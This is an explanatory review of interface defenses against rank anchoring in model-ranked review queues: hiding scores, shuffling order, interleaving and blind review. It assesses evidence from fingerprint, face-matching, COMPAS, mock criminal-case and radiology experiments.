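# Interface defenses against rank anchoring: hiding scores, shuffling order and blind review

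## What is rank anchoring, and what do the defenses change?

Rank anchoring occurs when a person checks a list sorted by a model, and an item's rank or score affects their judgment of it, or the effort they spend on it, more than the ranking's accuracy warrants. An accurate ranking ought to influence a reviewer to some degree, so only the excess counts as anchoring. Designers of review software can try to limit it by withholding the score until the reviewer has judged the item, shuffling the order, mixing in items the model did not select, or sending items to a second reviewer who sees neither the score nor the first verdict. Most of the evidence on these designs comes from fingerprint examination, face matching, medicine and document review.

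Intelligence agencies have a practical interest in the answer because they collect far more than their analysts can read. The US National Security Agency (NSA) automates speaker identification and translation in more than 90 languages. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It*, this lets analysts triage millions of intercepted communications and concentrate on the relevant fraction. The agency wants more of this automation, and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* that its cybersecurity chief expects tasks of days or weeks to go "much faster". In Britain, a study from the Alan Turing Institute also saw promise in machine learning for triage. According to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*, the study cautioned that how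 analysts handle the output depends heavily on their working context.

### From the model to the analyst

A triage queue is a list of items that a model has selected or ordered for human review. In the simplest arrangement, the model gives each item a score, which is its estimate of how relevant, similar or threatening the item is. Software sorts the items by score and shows the analyst the list, highest first, perhaps with the score beside each item. The analyst opens an item, reads it and records a verdict. The queue's prevalence is the share of its items that are truly relevant.

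Take an invented batch of 1,000 intercepts, 20 of them relevant, which a model has ranked as follows.

| Model's rank (invented batch) | Intercepts | Relevant | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| 51–100 | 50 | 4, spread evenly | 8% |
| 101–1,000 | 900 | 6 | 0.7% |
| Whole batch | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

An analyst has 300 minutes and needs 3 minutes for each intercept, so she can open 100. If she works down the ranking from the top, she can find 14 of the 20 relevant intercepts, compared with an average of 2 if she opens 100 at random. The ranking therefore helps her a great deal, even though 40 of its top 50 intercepts are irrelevant and she will never reach six of the relevant ones.

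### Effort and judgment

Rank can act on her through effort: she gives less time to items lower down, or none. Researchers on web search have a formal version of this. The "examination hypothesis", as Gollapudi and Panigrahy (2010), in *Revisiting the Examination Hypothesis with Query Specific Position Bias*, set it out, holds that a user examines each position on the page with a certain probability and then clicks according to the relevance of what stands there:

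$$P(\text{click}) = P(\text{user examines the position}) \times \text{relevance of the item}$$

In this model, a low-ranked item loses clicks even if nobody has judged it to be worse. The same thing can happen in the invented batch. If the analyst spends 4 minutes on each of the top 50 intercepts, she uses 200 minutes, and the remaining 100 minutes cover only 33 more at her normal pace. She doesn't read the last 17 of the top 100, so she misses between one and two relevant intercepts.

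The other route is judgment. The analyst reads two intercepts with equal care but finds the one at rank 4 more suspicious than she would have found the same text at rank 96. The examination hypothesis leaves this out because it treats position as irrelevant once the user has looked at a result. Eye-tracking results suggest that position still matters at that point. In experiments by Joachims and colleagues, summarized in *Biases in Scholarly Recommender Systems* (2023), users looked less at results lower on the page, as the effort route predicts. But they also clicked the first result substantially more often than the second, even though they viewed the two almost equally often. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality, because a search engine normally puts the better result first.

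Shuffling a list helps separate the effect of position from that of relevance. *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems* (2018) covers ten million article recommendations to users of a digital library, Sowiport, and a reference manager, JabRef, with some of the lists in random order. The top position drew 53% more clicks in Sowiport than it would have without any bias, and 87% more in JabRef, and the study attributes the excess to position, whatever the article's relevance. These results are only loosely informative about analysts, because a library user has no duty to reach a verdict on every item and may click the first entry without ever looking at the second. Clicks don't distinguish an effect on attention from an effect on judgment, so an experiment on rank anchoring has to record time spent and verdicts separately.

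### Anchoring, automation bias and the pull of first place

Anchoring in the strict sense concerns numbers. *The Anchoring Effect in AI-Assisted Decisions* (Yocco, 2026) describes the experiment that made it famous. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people spin a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then estimate what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. People start from the number they see and adjust away from it, but they tend to stop once they reach a value that seems good enough. In a triage queue, the anchor would be the printed score. An analyst who sees 0.91 might come down to 0.7, even though she would have given 0.4 based on the text alone.

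Automation bias is undue deference to a machine, and it can occur even when the machine shows no number. It produces errors of omission, where a person overlooks something because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, where a person acts on a wrong recommendation. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concluded that both experts and novices make these errors, that neither training nor instructions prevent them, and that attention plays a central part. These conclusions are a large part of the case for changing the interface instead of warning the analyst.

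A preference for whatever comes first requires neither a number nor a machine, and could show up in an alphabetical list.

Rank anchoring is the broader term for a shift from any of these causes that exceeds what the ranking's accuracy justifies. The causes still need separating because they call for different remedies. Deleting the printed score would eliminate anchoring in the strict sense, but automation bias would remain as long as the analyst knows that a model chose the order. Experiments with fingerprint examiners, who compare a crime-scene print against a ranked list of candidates, have begun to distinguish the effect of score from that of position.

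### What each design takes out of view

A judge-first design records the analyst's own judgment before it shows the model's score or recommendation. It targets the judgment route, since a score she hasn't seen can't influence her first judgment. A sorted list partly defeats this purpose, because an analyst who knows that the queue runs from high to low can roughly infer the hidden score from an item's position. The design also doesn't affect effort unless the order changes too.

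Because judge-first designs collect two judgments, one before the score and one after it, they allow a direct measurement of how far the score moves people. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

Suppose an analyst estimates a 30% chance that an intercept is relevant, then sees a model score of 80% and revises her estimate to 45%. Her weight of advice is (45 − 30) ÷ (80 − 30), or 0.3. It would be 0 if she had ignored the score and 1 if she had adopted it. The measure doesn't show whether she was right to revise her estimate, so a design that lowers it isn't necessarily an improvement. It also can't be computed for an ordinary queue with visible scores, because the analyst never forms an initial estimate of her own.

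Order randomization shuffles the items so that position carries no information about the score. This could block both routes. Reviewers still read tired or in a hurry at the end of a shift, but this affects high-scoring and low-scoring items alike, and an item's position no longer gives them a reason to believe or doubt it. Both effects depend on hiding the scores as well.

Interleaving mixes low-ranked, unranked or planted items into the queue without marking them. With shuffling alone, an analyst can still infer that the model picked every item in the queue, and interleaving removes that cue. An analyst who knows that some items came from the bottom 900 has less reason to presume that any given item matters. Interleaving is also the only one of the four defenses that by itself puts some of those 900 in front of a person, so it affects effort as well.

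In blind review, a second person judges an item without seeing the model's output or the first reviewer's verdict. The first analyst's screen doesn't change, so she may be just as anchored as before. Blind review adds a second verdict that neither the rank nor a colleague has influenced, and this helps only if somebody acts when the two verdicts differ. But if the second reviewer receives the items in the model's order, their position can still influence the verdict.

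### When following the rank is sensible

All four designs withhold information that may be useful. In the invented batch, one in five of the top 50 intercepts is relevant, compared with about one in 150 of the bottom 900. An analyst who treated the two groups alike would discard most of the information in the model's ranking.

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, offer a way to state how much influence is too much. They start from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, and attach an exponent to each ingredient. In odds form, and in the terms of a triage queue, their model reads:

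$$\text{odds of relevance} = (\text{prior odds})^{\gamma} \times (\text{evidence in the text})^{\alpha} \times (\text{evidence in the rank})^{\beta}$$

Each piece of evidence is a ratio that measures how many times more common this text, or this rank, is among relevant items than among irrelevant ones. A rational reviewer has all three exponents at 1, and anchoring means that β is above 1.

In the invented batch, the prior odds of relevance are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. Half of the relevant intercepts rank in the top 50 but only 4% of the irrelevant ones do, so a top-50 rank multiplies the odds by about 12. A rank in the bottom 900 multiplies them by about a third. Suppose an intercept contains a kind of text that is five times as common among relevant intercepts as among irrelevant ones. A rational analyst would give it a 56% chance of being relevant if it ranked in the top 50, and a 3% chance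 if it ranked in the bottom 900. This large gap is legitimate, even though the wording is identical. With β at 2, the figures become 94% and 1%. Rank anchoring is the excess over 56% and the shortfall below 3%.

The formula treats text and rank as independent evidence, but a triage model has usually processed the same text that the analyst reads, so the formula counts some evidence twice and 56% is probably too high. To weigh a rank properly, the analyst also needs to know how often items at that rank turn out to be relevant, which somebody must have measured.

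That second condition is central to a dispute over the experiment that Rastogi and colleagues ran with their model. They recruited 47 crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to predict from ten facts about a student whether the student would pass a course. In 15 practice trials, the workers learned that an AI was 85% accurate. It was that accurate in those trials, but only 66.5% accurate on the test set. The workers then judged 36 students with the AI's prediction in view. For eight of these students, the researchers had flipped a correct prediction. Workers had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, with the limit set for each block of nine. They rejected 48% of the flipped predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The researchers interpreted this as anchoring that wears off as people get time to adjust. The effect is not strong, since the lower end of the confidence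 interval for the time trend is just above zero.

In *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, Jason Collins (2025) argues that the workers were right to rely on the AI, because they had been told it was 85% accurate and had watched it perform at that level. In his view, the stated accuracy created a reasonable prior belief, and it makes little sense to call people biased for acting on information that the experimenters designed to mislead them. He adds that workers' disagreement with the AI reveals little about how they reach their decisions, because the data would look the same whether a worker was adjusting away from an anchor or deferring unless she saw a clear reason not to.

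His other argument bears more directly on interface design. In a second experiment, Rastogi and colleagues gave 479 workers the same task with a weaker AI, right 60% of the time, and varied whether people saw its predictions and how long they had. Workers without the AI scored 61.9% overall, and the four assisted groups scored between 61% and 61.9%. But the assisted groups did worse than unaided workers where the AI was wrong and, on Collins's reading of the charts, markedly better where it was right. He also sees a pattern across the groups in which whatever made people follow wrong advice less also made them follow right advice less. Researchers call accepting wrong machine advice overreliance and rejecting correct machine advice underreliance. Collins thinks underreliance is the more common problem in statistical tasks like this one, since the machine usually beats the person and the pair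 usually does worse than the machine alone.

One group in the second experiment fits his pattern badly. These workers got 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 when it was high, and a label told them whether it was low or high. When the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, they were right 43.8% of the time, against 36% to 38% in the other assisted groups. Unaided workers still did far better, at 61.8%. On all other trials, Rastogi and colleagues report similar results across the assisted groups. No group received the label without the matching time limits, so the experiment can't show how much the label contributed. But if the label did help, the result counts against designs that hide scores, because a score is often the analyst's only sign that the model's confidence is low.

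Collins's objection shows that less influence is not always better, but an agency still pays an analyst to catch the model's errors, and a verdict that merely repeats the rank adds nothing. Yocco points out that a reviewer whose judgment leans toward the recommendation is less likely to catch those errors.

Both concerns fit into one piece of arithmetic. Rastogi and colleagues split a reviewer's accuracy into the cases where the AI is right and the cases where it is wrong, and the effect of a defense follows from the split:

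$$\text{change in accuracy} = (\text{drop in wrong advice accepted}) \times (\text{share wrong}) - (\text{drop in right advice accepted}) \times (\text{share right})$$

A hypothetical defense cuts acceptance of wrong advice from 60% to 40% and acceptance of right advice from 95% to 90%. If the model is right 60% of the time, accuracy rises by 5 points (8 gained, 3 lost). If the model is right 85% of the time, the same defense, with the same effect on acceptance, lowers accuracy by 1.25 points (3 gained, 4.25 lost).

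Overall accuracy is a poor measure for a triage queue. An analyst who marked all 1,000 intercepts irrelevant would be 98% accurate, and missing a threat may do far more harm than reading a harmless message. A test of any of the four designs therefore has to report two results separately. The first is better judgment on the items that the model misplaced, such as the 40 irrelevant intercepts in the top 50 and the 10 relevant ones below it. The second is that this gain exceeds the loss on the items that the model placed correctly, when each kind of mistake is weighted by the harm it does.

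## Is it the score or the position that sways reviewers?

An agency could hide a model's scores but keep the list sorted, or shuffle the list but keep the scores visible. Which would help more depends on whether reviewers respond to a candidate's score or its position in the list. The fullest attempt to separate the two effects with working professionals comes from fingerprint examination. Police laboratories search a database for matches to a crime-scene print with an automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS), which returns a ranked and scored list of the most similar prints. An examiner then compares each candidate with the crime-scene print and decides whether the same finger left both.

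In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim (2011) report three experiments in which they slipped manipulated lists into the normal workload of 23 examiners, all qualified to testify as experts in court. The examiners worked through remote examination software and believed they were handling real cases. This is the main strength of the research, since people who know they are in a study of bias tend to behave differently.

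### Moving the right print up and down the list

Experiment 1 used 160 crime-scene prints of medium or low quality, each with a list of 10 or 20 candidates. For each print, some examiners received a list without the match, while others received a list with the match first, near the top (second of 10 or third of 20), low down (8th or 15th) or last. Examiners had to compare every candidate, even after finding a match, and call each one an identification, an exclusion or inconclusive. They made 55,200 comparisons, of which 1,832 involved a true match.

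Examiners missed 502 of those matches, or 27.4%, by excluding the right print or calling it inconclusive. The miss rate was 26.2% at the top, 28.3% near the top, 31.3% low down and 26.3% at the bottom. Examiners did almost as well at the bottom as at the top, though they should have done worst at the bottom if they simply trusted the ranking. Differences of this size could easily arise by chance (p = .336, where p is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if position had no effect).

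That result rules out a large advantage for the top place on a list, but not a modest one. The published percentages imply 920 matches at the top and 304 at each of the three lower places. Examiners missed 241 of the 920 at the top (26.2%) and 261 of the 912 lower down (28.6%). The gap is 2.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to +6.5 if each comparison counts as independent.

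Position had a clearer effect on time. Examiners spent longer on the matching print when it headed the list than when it stood anywhere else (p < .001 for position overall), even though the time for the bottom print included some extra button presses to submit the list. Dror and Wertheim conclude that examiners treat the same print differently depending on its rank. Some of the extra time may instead come from examiners needing to study the crime-scene print when they open a new list, before they compare anything with it.

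Extra time on the top candidate may also be sensible. By the counts above, the top candidate was a true match in one list out of four, while fewer than one in fifty of the lower candidates were. The examiners couldn't have known these figures, but Dror and Wertheim note that most hits in real AFIS work come from the top of the list. Only time beyond what those odds justify would count as rank anchoring, and we can't measure that excess from this experiment.

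The argument that position changes verdicts rests on a regression that combines position with comparison time. Quick comparisons produced more misses wherever the match stood, but position and time also interacted (p = .007). With "top" equal to 1 when the match heads the list and 0 otherwise, the fitted model is:

$$\text{log-odds of a miss} = 1.97 - 0.59\log(\text{time}) - 1.35\,\text{top} + 0.28\,\text{top}\times\log(\text{time})$$

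When an examiner works fast enough that the model predicts a 50% miss rate for a match lower in the list, it predicts 40% for a match at the top. Dror and Wertheim say this advantage for the top position shrinks when examiners take longer, but their coefficients imply that it reverses. At a pace slow enough to give a 15% miss rate lower down, the model predicts 21% at the top. The predicted rates are equal at about 29%, close to the overall average miss rate, which helps explain why position made no difference overall.

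The interaction is weaker evidence than its p-value suggests. Examiners chose their own pace, and Dror and Wertheim caution that the link between time and error is only a correlation. The model also has no term for the individual examiner, so a few hasty examiners could account for much of the pattern.

### The false matches at the top

Examiners also made 49 false identifications, declaring a match between prints from different fingers. These clustered in the top two places of the candidate list. In the fitted models, the odds of a false identification fell by about 35% with each step down a 10-candidate list and by about 42% with each step down a 20-candidate list.

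Many of the 49 false identifications were probably accidental clicks. In 37 cases, the examiner had marked more than one candidate on the same list as a match, even though examiners knew a list could contain at most one. Some told the researchers that double clicks were a likely cause. Without those cases, 12 false identifications remain, still mostly near the top of the lists, although the trend in the 20-candidate lists is no longer statistically significant (p = .090).

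Similarity could explain the clustering. AFIS places the closest look-alikes at the top, so honest mistakes would collect there even if examiners paid no attention to rank. Dror and Wertheim reply that some of these errors occurred on lists that also contained the right print lower down, and argue that those lists should have produced no false identifications if similarity alone had guided the examiners. But this assumes that examiners recognize the right print when they see it, and the examiners missed it more than a quarter of the time. The reply also depends heavily on the probable slips. Excluding them removes all four false identifications on 20-candidate lists that contained the match, and the pattern on the equivalent 10-candidate lists isn't significant (p = .100).

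The count of 12 may still understate the danger, because the candidates came from a database of just over 3,000 sets of fingerprints, which holds few convincing look-alikes. Operational systems search tens of millions. Dror and Wertheim cite the wrongful identification in the Madrid bombing case, where a database search turned up a remarkably similar print from the wrong person. They also warn against treating the 27.4% miss rate as typical of the profession. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025) describes a study designed to measure examiners' accuracy on candidates from the FBI's system.

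### Attaching scores to the wrong prints

Experiment 2 used new prints and altered the scores. In some lists, Dror and Wertheim stretched the range of scores, raising the highest and lowering the lowest. This had no clear effect on misses (p = .186). In other lists, they paired images with scores at random, so a candidate's rank no longer indicated how well it matched. Misses were then more common (p = .004). If half the matches fell in each condition, the fitted effect corresponds to a rise in the miss rate from about 21% to 28%.

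Dror and Wertheim suggest that this rise came from examiners deferring to high scores, but in a sorted list, changing a print's score also changes its position. Randomly attaching scores to prints roughly halved the average score of the true match, from 2,936 to 1,539, and must often have moved it down the list as well. The result therefore shows that score and position together can affect experts' verdicts, but it doesn't separate their effects.

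Stretching the score range isolates the effect of the score better, but it is a mild intervention. The order on screen stayed the same, and a raw score in the thousands may mean little to an examiner, unlike a confidence of 98 out of 100. A null result is therefore weak evidence that scores don't matter.

The 31 false identifications in Experiment 2 again clustered near the top of the list. This counts somewhat against the look-alike explanation, because random attachment should have scattered the look-alikes throughout the list. However, the analysis pooled the scrambled lists with those in their original order, so most of the clustering could have come from the latter.

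Experiment 3 combined the manipulations with another fresh set of prints, and the earlier effects largely failed to reappear:

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True matches compared | 1,832 | 1,224 | 1,832 |
| Matches missed | 27.4% | 24.8% | 15.6% |
| Effect of the match's set position on misses | None overall (p = .336) | Not varied separately | None (p = .884) |
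| Effect of random image–score pairing on misses | Not tested | More misses (p = .004) | None (p = .568) |
| Effect of stretched scores on misses | Not tested | None (p = .186) | None (p = .467) |
| Effect of the match's set position on time | Longer at the top (p < .001) | Not reported | None (p = .299) |
| False identifications | 49 | 31 | 22 |

Examiners in Experiment 3 spent longer on candidates with higher scores, but not on the top match. A further regression, which kept or dropped terms according to how much they improved the fit, showed several interactions between score, position and time, some of them opposite to what the researchers predicted. Searching through that many combinations can produce patterns by chance, so these interactions need to be tested again before anyone designs an interface based on them.

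One possible reason for the difference is that the new prints were easier to compare, which would fit the lower miss rate. Examiners would then have needed outside cues less. Dror and Wertheim note that context has more influence when an image is poor.

They nevertheless conclude in their abstract that position, but not score, affects examiners. The three experiments don't support such a clear distinction. Position affected time in Experiment 1, score affected time in Experiment 3, and the overall miss rate clearly changed only when both cues changed at once.

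None of the experiments tested the defense, because no group of examiners saw the candidates in a known random order with the scores hidden. Dror and Wertheim write that software could easily present the list that way, but that "it is far from clear if that is warranted". The ranking might help examiners more than it misleads them, and only a comparison with a group given an unranked list could show whether it does.

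The experiments also provide limited evidence about effort because examiners had to compare every candidate. Where laboratories let an examiner stop at the first identification, as some do, position could cause misses because nobody opens the later candidates.

### How the result grew in the retelling

Later papers often summarize the fingerprint work more strongly than the original report does. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) write that the researchers randomized the order of the search results and that examiners more often called the top print a match, whether or not it was one. In Experiment 1, however, the researchers moved only the matching print, and only among set positions. Examiners identified it about as often at the bottom as at the top. A small number of false identifications did cluster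 at the top, but many of them were probably slips.

The difference matters in practice because fingerprint specialists are already considering whether to remove scores and shuffle candidate lists, as Gibb and Riemen (2023) discuss in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*. The experiments are a reason to test the change, but they don't show how many errors it would prevent.

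### Faces with invented scores

Stewart and Kukucka ran their own experiment with 149 members of the public recruited online. Each participant saw a surveillance image of an armed robber and three faces that a facial recognition program had supposedly found. The faces carried confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84, which were unrelated to their resemblance to the robber. Participants rated how similar each face was to the robber from 1 to 7, then chose one of the three or "none of them".

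Faces with higher scores received higher ratings. Those with a score of 98 averaged 4.21, those with 90 averaged 3.58 and those with 84 averaged 3.20 (p < .001 overall). The differences between 98 and 90 and between 90 and 84 were both statistically significant.

This effect may not come from the score alone, because the method section shows that each score always appeared in the same position. The first candidate had the 98, the second the 90 and the third the 84, while the faces rotated among those positions. People who rated the first face more generously, whatever its score, would have produced the same pattern. The researchers could have separated the two effects by shuffling the scores independently of position.

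The display also didn't change whom participants accused in this study, although it changed how alike two faces seemed. Among the 110 participants who chose one of the three faces, 34.5% chose the face with 98, 31.8% the face with 90 and 33.6% the face with 84 (p = .938). All 110 were wrong, since none of the faces belonged to the robber. Stewart and Kukucka report this null result, but their discussion still says that automation bias impeded attempts to identify the perpetrator.

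A second task gave participants biographical notes instead of scores, and the notes did affect their choices. Participants directed 51.2% of their accusations at the face with a note about previous convictions for similar crimes, 26.2% at the one described as having been in prison at the time, and 22.6% at the one with a note about military service. A sentence may sway people more than a number does, but this isn't a fair comparison because the second task used Black faces and the scored task used White ones. The result still gives designers a reason to look at the notes and tags beside an item as well as its score.

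The peer reviews published with the article raise further limitations. Participants did the scored task only once, so they had no chance to learn how far to trust the software. They were also untrained, whereas forensic face examiners work slowly and tend to be more cautious. The researchers kept all 149 participants in the analysis, although their original plan for attention checks would have left only 21. They argue that inattentive participants usually make an effect look smaller. That is plausible, but it also means that the null result for accusations deserves little weight.

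### A verdict or a number without a list

Experiments that show one item at a time avoid the problem of position. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) gave 376 volunteers in Maryland a paper booklet of face pairs to judge. One group saw the pairs without labels. The other two groups saw each pair labeled "same person" or "different people", with the label attributed to a computer in one group and to a human in the other. Within each of these two groups, half the volunteers saw a given pair with one label and half with the other, so the labels held no information about whether the faces belonged to the same person.

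Under a "same person" label, volunteers accepted 72% of the true matches and 25% of the false ones. Under a "different people" label, they accepted 66% and 17%. Howard and colleagues analyzed these figures with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two kinds of item apart from how much evidence they demand before saying yes:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

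$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{hit rate}) + z(\text{false alarm rate})\right]$$

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The hit rate is the share of true matches accepted, and the false alarm rate is the share of false matches accepted. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a higher c means a stricter standard. The value of d′ was 1.24 under "same" and 1.38 under "different", with overlapping confidence intervals. The value of c rose from 0.05 to 0.27, and its confidence intervals did not overlap.

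So the labels changed how much evidence volunteers required, while any change in discrimination was too small to establish. If the labels had made volunteers look less carefully, d′ should have been lower than in the unlabeled group. This points to the judgment route rather than the effort route, at least for people with no time limit and only 12 pairs to analyze. The average shift was modest, about 0.4 of a step on a seven-point scale of certainty.

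The booklet contained no ranks or numerical scores, but its labels resemble the verdict implied when an analyst knows that a model selected an item.

The best evidence on the effect of the score alone comes from *The effects of mixing machine learning and human judgement* (Vaccaro and Waldo, 2019). The study used COMPAS, a program that many US courts consult to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Crowd workers read profiles of 40 real defendants and gave each a risk score. One group saw the COMPAS scores lowered by three points, and the other saw them raised by three, within limits of 0 and 10. The groups' average ratings were 3.88 and 5.96, respectively (p < .0001).

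No ranking was on display, so position can't explain the gap. Because chance decided which score a worker saw, a comparison between the groups can also take the place of the initial estimate that the weight of advice requires:

$$\text{anchoring index} = \frac{\text{mean judgment with high score} - \text{mean judgment with low score}}{\text{high score} - \text{low score}}$$

An index of 0 means that people ignored the displayed score, and 1 means that their judgments moved as far as the score did. The displayed scores differed by at most six points, so the average ratings moved at least a third as far as the scores. Vaccaro and Waldo put the average index across defendants at 57%.

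This is strong evidence that seeing a number can shift a numerical judgment, but the experiment made anchoring easy to detect. The workers answered with the same kind of number they had just read, whereas an analyst often has to decide only whether to escalate an item. Relying on COMPAS also wasn't foolish. In an earlier experiment by Vaccaro and Waldo, the unaltered program was right 65% of the time and unaided workers 54.2%. The workers had no way of knowing that someone had tampered with the advice, and Collins raised a similar objection to the student-prediction experiment.

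### Which cue each defense has to remove

A judge-first design has to withhold the score, and the COMPAS experiment gives good reason to think this matters when reviewers give their judgment as a number. The case for withholding it is weaker for yes-or-no verdicts, and weaker still for trained examiners, whose misses didn't clearly change when the researchers stretched the scores. In both the scrambled fingerprint lists and the face experiment, score and position changed together, so neither result shows that hiding the score alone would be enough.

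Order randomization removes position as a cue, but there is little evidence that position alone changes an expert's verdict, mainly one interaction with comparison time and a few false identifications. An effect on attention is more plausible, given the longer times in Experiment 1 and the clicks in the library recommendation study, although Experiment 3 did not reproduce the difference in time. The experimental evidence is stronger for scores, which reviewers can still see if the software only shuffles the queue.

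Interleaving is meant to remove the verdict implied by an item's presence in the queue. The face-pair labels are the closest evidence that such a verdict shifts people's standards, but they are only an analogy. The volunteers read an explicit "same" or "different" on each page, while an analyst would have to infer the model's verdict from seeing the item at all.

Blind review has to hide the first analyst's conclusion as well as the score. Howard and colleagues found that labels from a human swayed volunteers as much as labels from a computer, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify a face (18%, against 8% for computers). If an agency hid only the score, the first analyst's conclusion could therefore sway the second reviewer just as much.

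## Does judging first and seeing the score afterwards help?

A judge-first design keeps the score from influencing the analyst's first verdict, provided the order of the queue doesn't reveal the score. But she may change her mind after seeing the score, and an agency usually acts on her final verdict. Protecting the first verdict helps only if the final one improves or if someone uses the first one.

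### What the software records

Suppose the analyst opens an intercept from the invented batch. She reads the text without seeing a score, then submits a verdict and a probability that the intercept is relevant. The software locks both answers, saves the time, and then shows the model's score, say 80%. She can keep or change her answers. The software saves any new answer beside the old one, perhaps with her reason for changing it.

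Small choices in this sequence can alter the result. If the form overwrites the reviewer's first answer, nobody can tell whether the score changed her mind. If it carries her first answer forward, she keeps that answer by doing nothing. If it asks her to confirm or modify the model's rating, the quickest response is to confirm it. The agency must also decide which answer counts. It could act on the revised answer, or keep the first one and send disagreements with the model to someone else.

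Many existing systems don't ask for a judgment before showing the score. In Catalonia, for example, officials see RisCanvi's rating of a prisoner's risk of reoffending, then confirm or modify it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal et al., 2024) cites research in which officials disagreed with RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners it classed as high-risk went on to reoffend. The 3.2% figure doesn't show whether the officials shared the system's view or deferred to it, but a log of their first judgments would.

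### Wrong advice about criminal cases

Agudo and colleagues built a simulation with the same two buttons, confirm and modify. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed toward guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

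In a randomized experiment, 74 people judged each case before seeing the AI's rating and 76 saw the rating first. Everyone answered twice, once with the rating on screen and once without. They chose a high, medium or low probability of guilt, and an answer was correct only if it matched the statements.

In the case where the AI was wrong, 66.2% of the people who judged first answered correctly before they saw the rating, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the rating first (p < .001). This is good evidence that a wrong rating biases a judgment made after seeing it, and that asking for the judgment first prevents this.

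The benefit mostly disappeared once the judge-first group saw the rating. Its accuracy fell from 66.2% to 43.2%, compared with 34.2% in the other group when its members could see the rating (p = .256). An agency would care most about the final answers, where the judge-first group led by 43.2% to 36.8%, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size in a sample this small.

The published counts also reveal how people went wrong with the rating on screen:

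| Answer while the wrong rating was on screen | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 32 (43%) | 26 (34%) |
| Medium probability of guilt | 32 (43%) | 35 (46%) |
| Same as the AI | 10 (14%) | 15 (20%) |

Few people adopted the AI's answer. Many more settled on "medium", which lay between the AI's rating and the verdict the statements supported. In the judge-first group, 49 people started with the correct answer and only 32 ended with it, so at least 17 gave up a correct judgment. The equivalent in a triage queue might be an analyst who rightly dismisses an intercept, sees a high score and marks it "unsure".

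Seeing the AI's rating first helped about as much when the AI was right as it hurt when the AI was wrong. Of the people who saw the rating first, 63.2% correctly judged both of the cases the AI got right, compared with 35.1% of those who judged without it (p < .001).

The second experiment, with 260 Spanish speakers from several countries, put this symmetry in doubt. It had nine cases, and the AI was wrong in three. Agudo and colleagues removed the more ambiguous statements and had people give their own judgment of guilt from 0 to 100.

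| Average judgment of guilt, without the AI on screen | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, statements point to innocence | 18.1 | 28.2 |
| AI wrong, statements point to guilt | 79.8 | 70.8 |
| AI right, statements point to innocence | 18.9 | 16.9 |
| AI right, statements point to guilt | 77.8 | 81.3 |

A wrong rating made judgments 9 or 10 points worse, while a correct one improved them by only 2 to 3.5 points. Agudo and colleagues treat the improvement as no difference because neither of the two comparisons was significant on its own. But their joint test was significant (p = .022), so correct ratings probably did help a little. On the raw averages, seeing the AI's rating first does more harm than good if the AI is wrong in more than about 22% of cases. The fictitious AI was wrong in 33% of cases, and seeing a more accurate one first could do more good than harm.

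The final answers again showed no clear benefit. With the wrong ratings on screen, 31.3% of the judge-first group answered all three cases correctly, compared with 29.5% of the group that saw the AI first (p = .765).

The participants were laypeople judging short, artificial cases that were meant to be easy. Even so, a correct first judgment didn't protect them from the AI's later error. Agudo and colleagues suggest that people should judge first, the AI should give a second opinion, and an auditor or committee should examine the disagreements. This would use people's first judgment before the score could influence it, but the experiments didn't test the arrangement.

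### Radiologists reading dog X-rays

Professionals responded very differently in *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022). Nineteen veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars completed the task. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided whether each of 33 findings was present. A real AI tool gave its confidence in every finding and flagged those at 60% or higher in red. Eleven radiologists saw this output with the X-ray. The other eight recorded provisional answers, clicked a button to reveal the output and could then revise their answers.

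The researchers treated the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists as the correct answer. Those radiologists often disagreed, partly because the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult images. Only about 7% of the possible findings were present according to the majority view.

Radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately agreed with it on 91% of findings, compared with 89% in the judge-first group (one-sided p = .04). The gap was widest on findings the AI flagged, where 71% of answers in the immediate group marked the finding present, compared with 65% in the judge-first group (p = .07). On unflagged findings, the figures were 7% and 8%.

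The 60% cutoff allows a sharper test of the flag's influence. Findings with confidence scores of 59% and 61% are nearly the same, but only the second gets a flag. In the immediate group, radiologists marked 20% of the findings just below the cutoff as present and 48% of those just above it, a 28-point jump. In the judge-first group, the figures were 25% and 40%, a 15-point jump. The judge-first radiologists had made nearly all their decisions before any flag appeared, so most of their jump probably reflects real differences between the images. The 13-point difference between the two jumps is therefore a better estimate of the flag's influence than the full 28 points.

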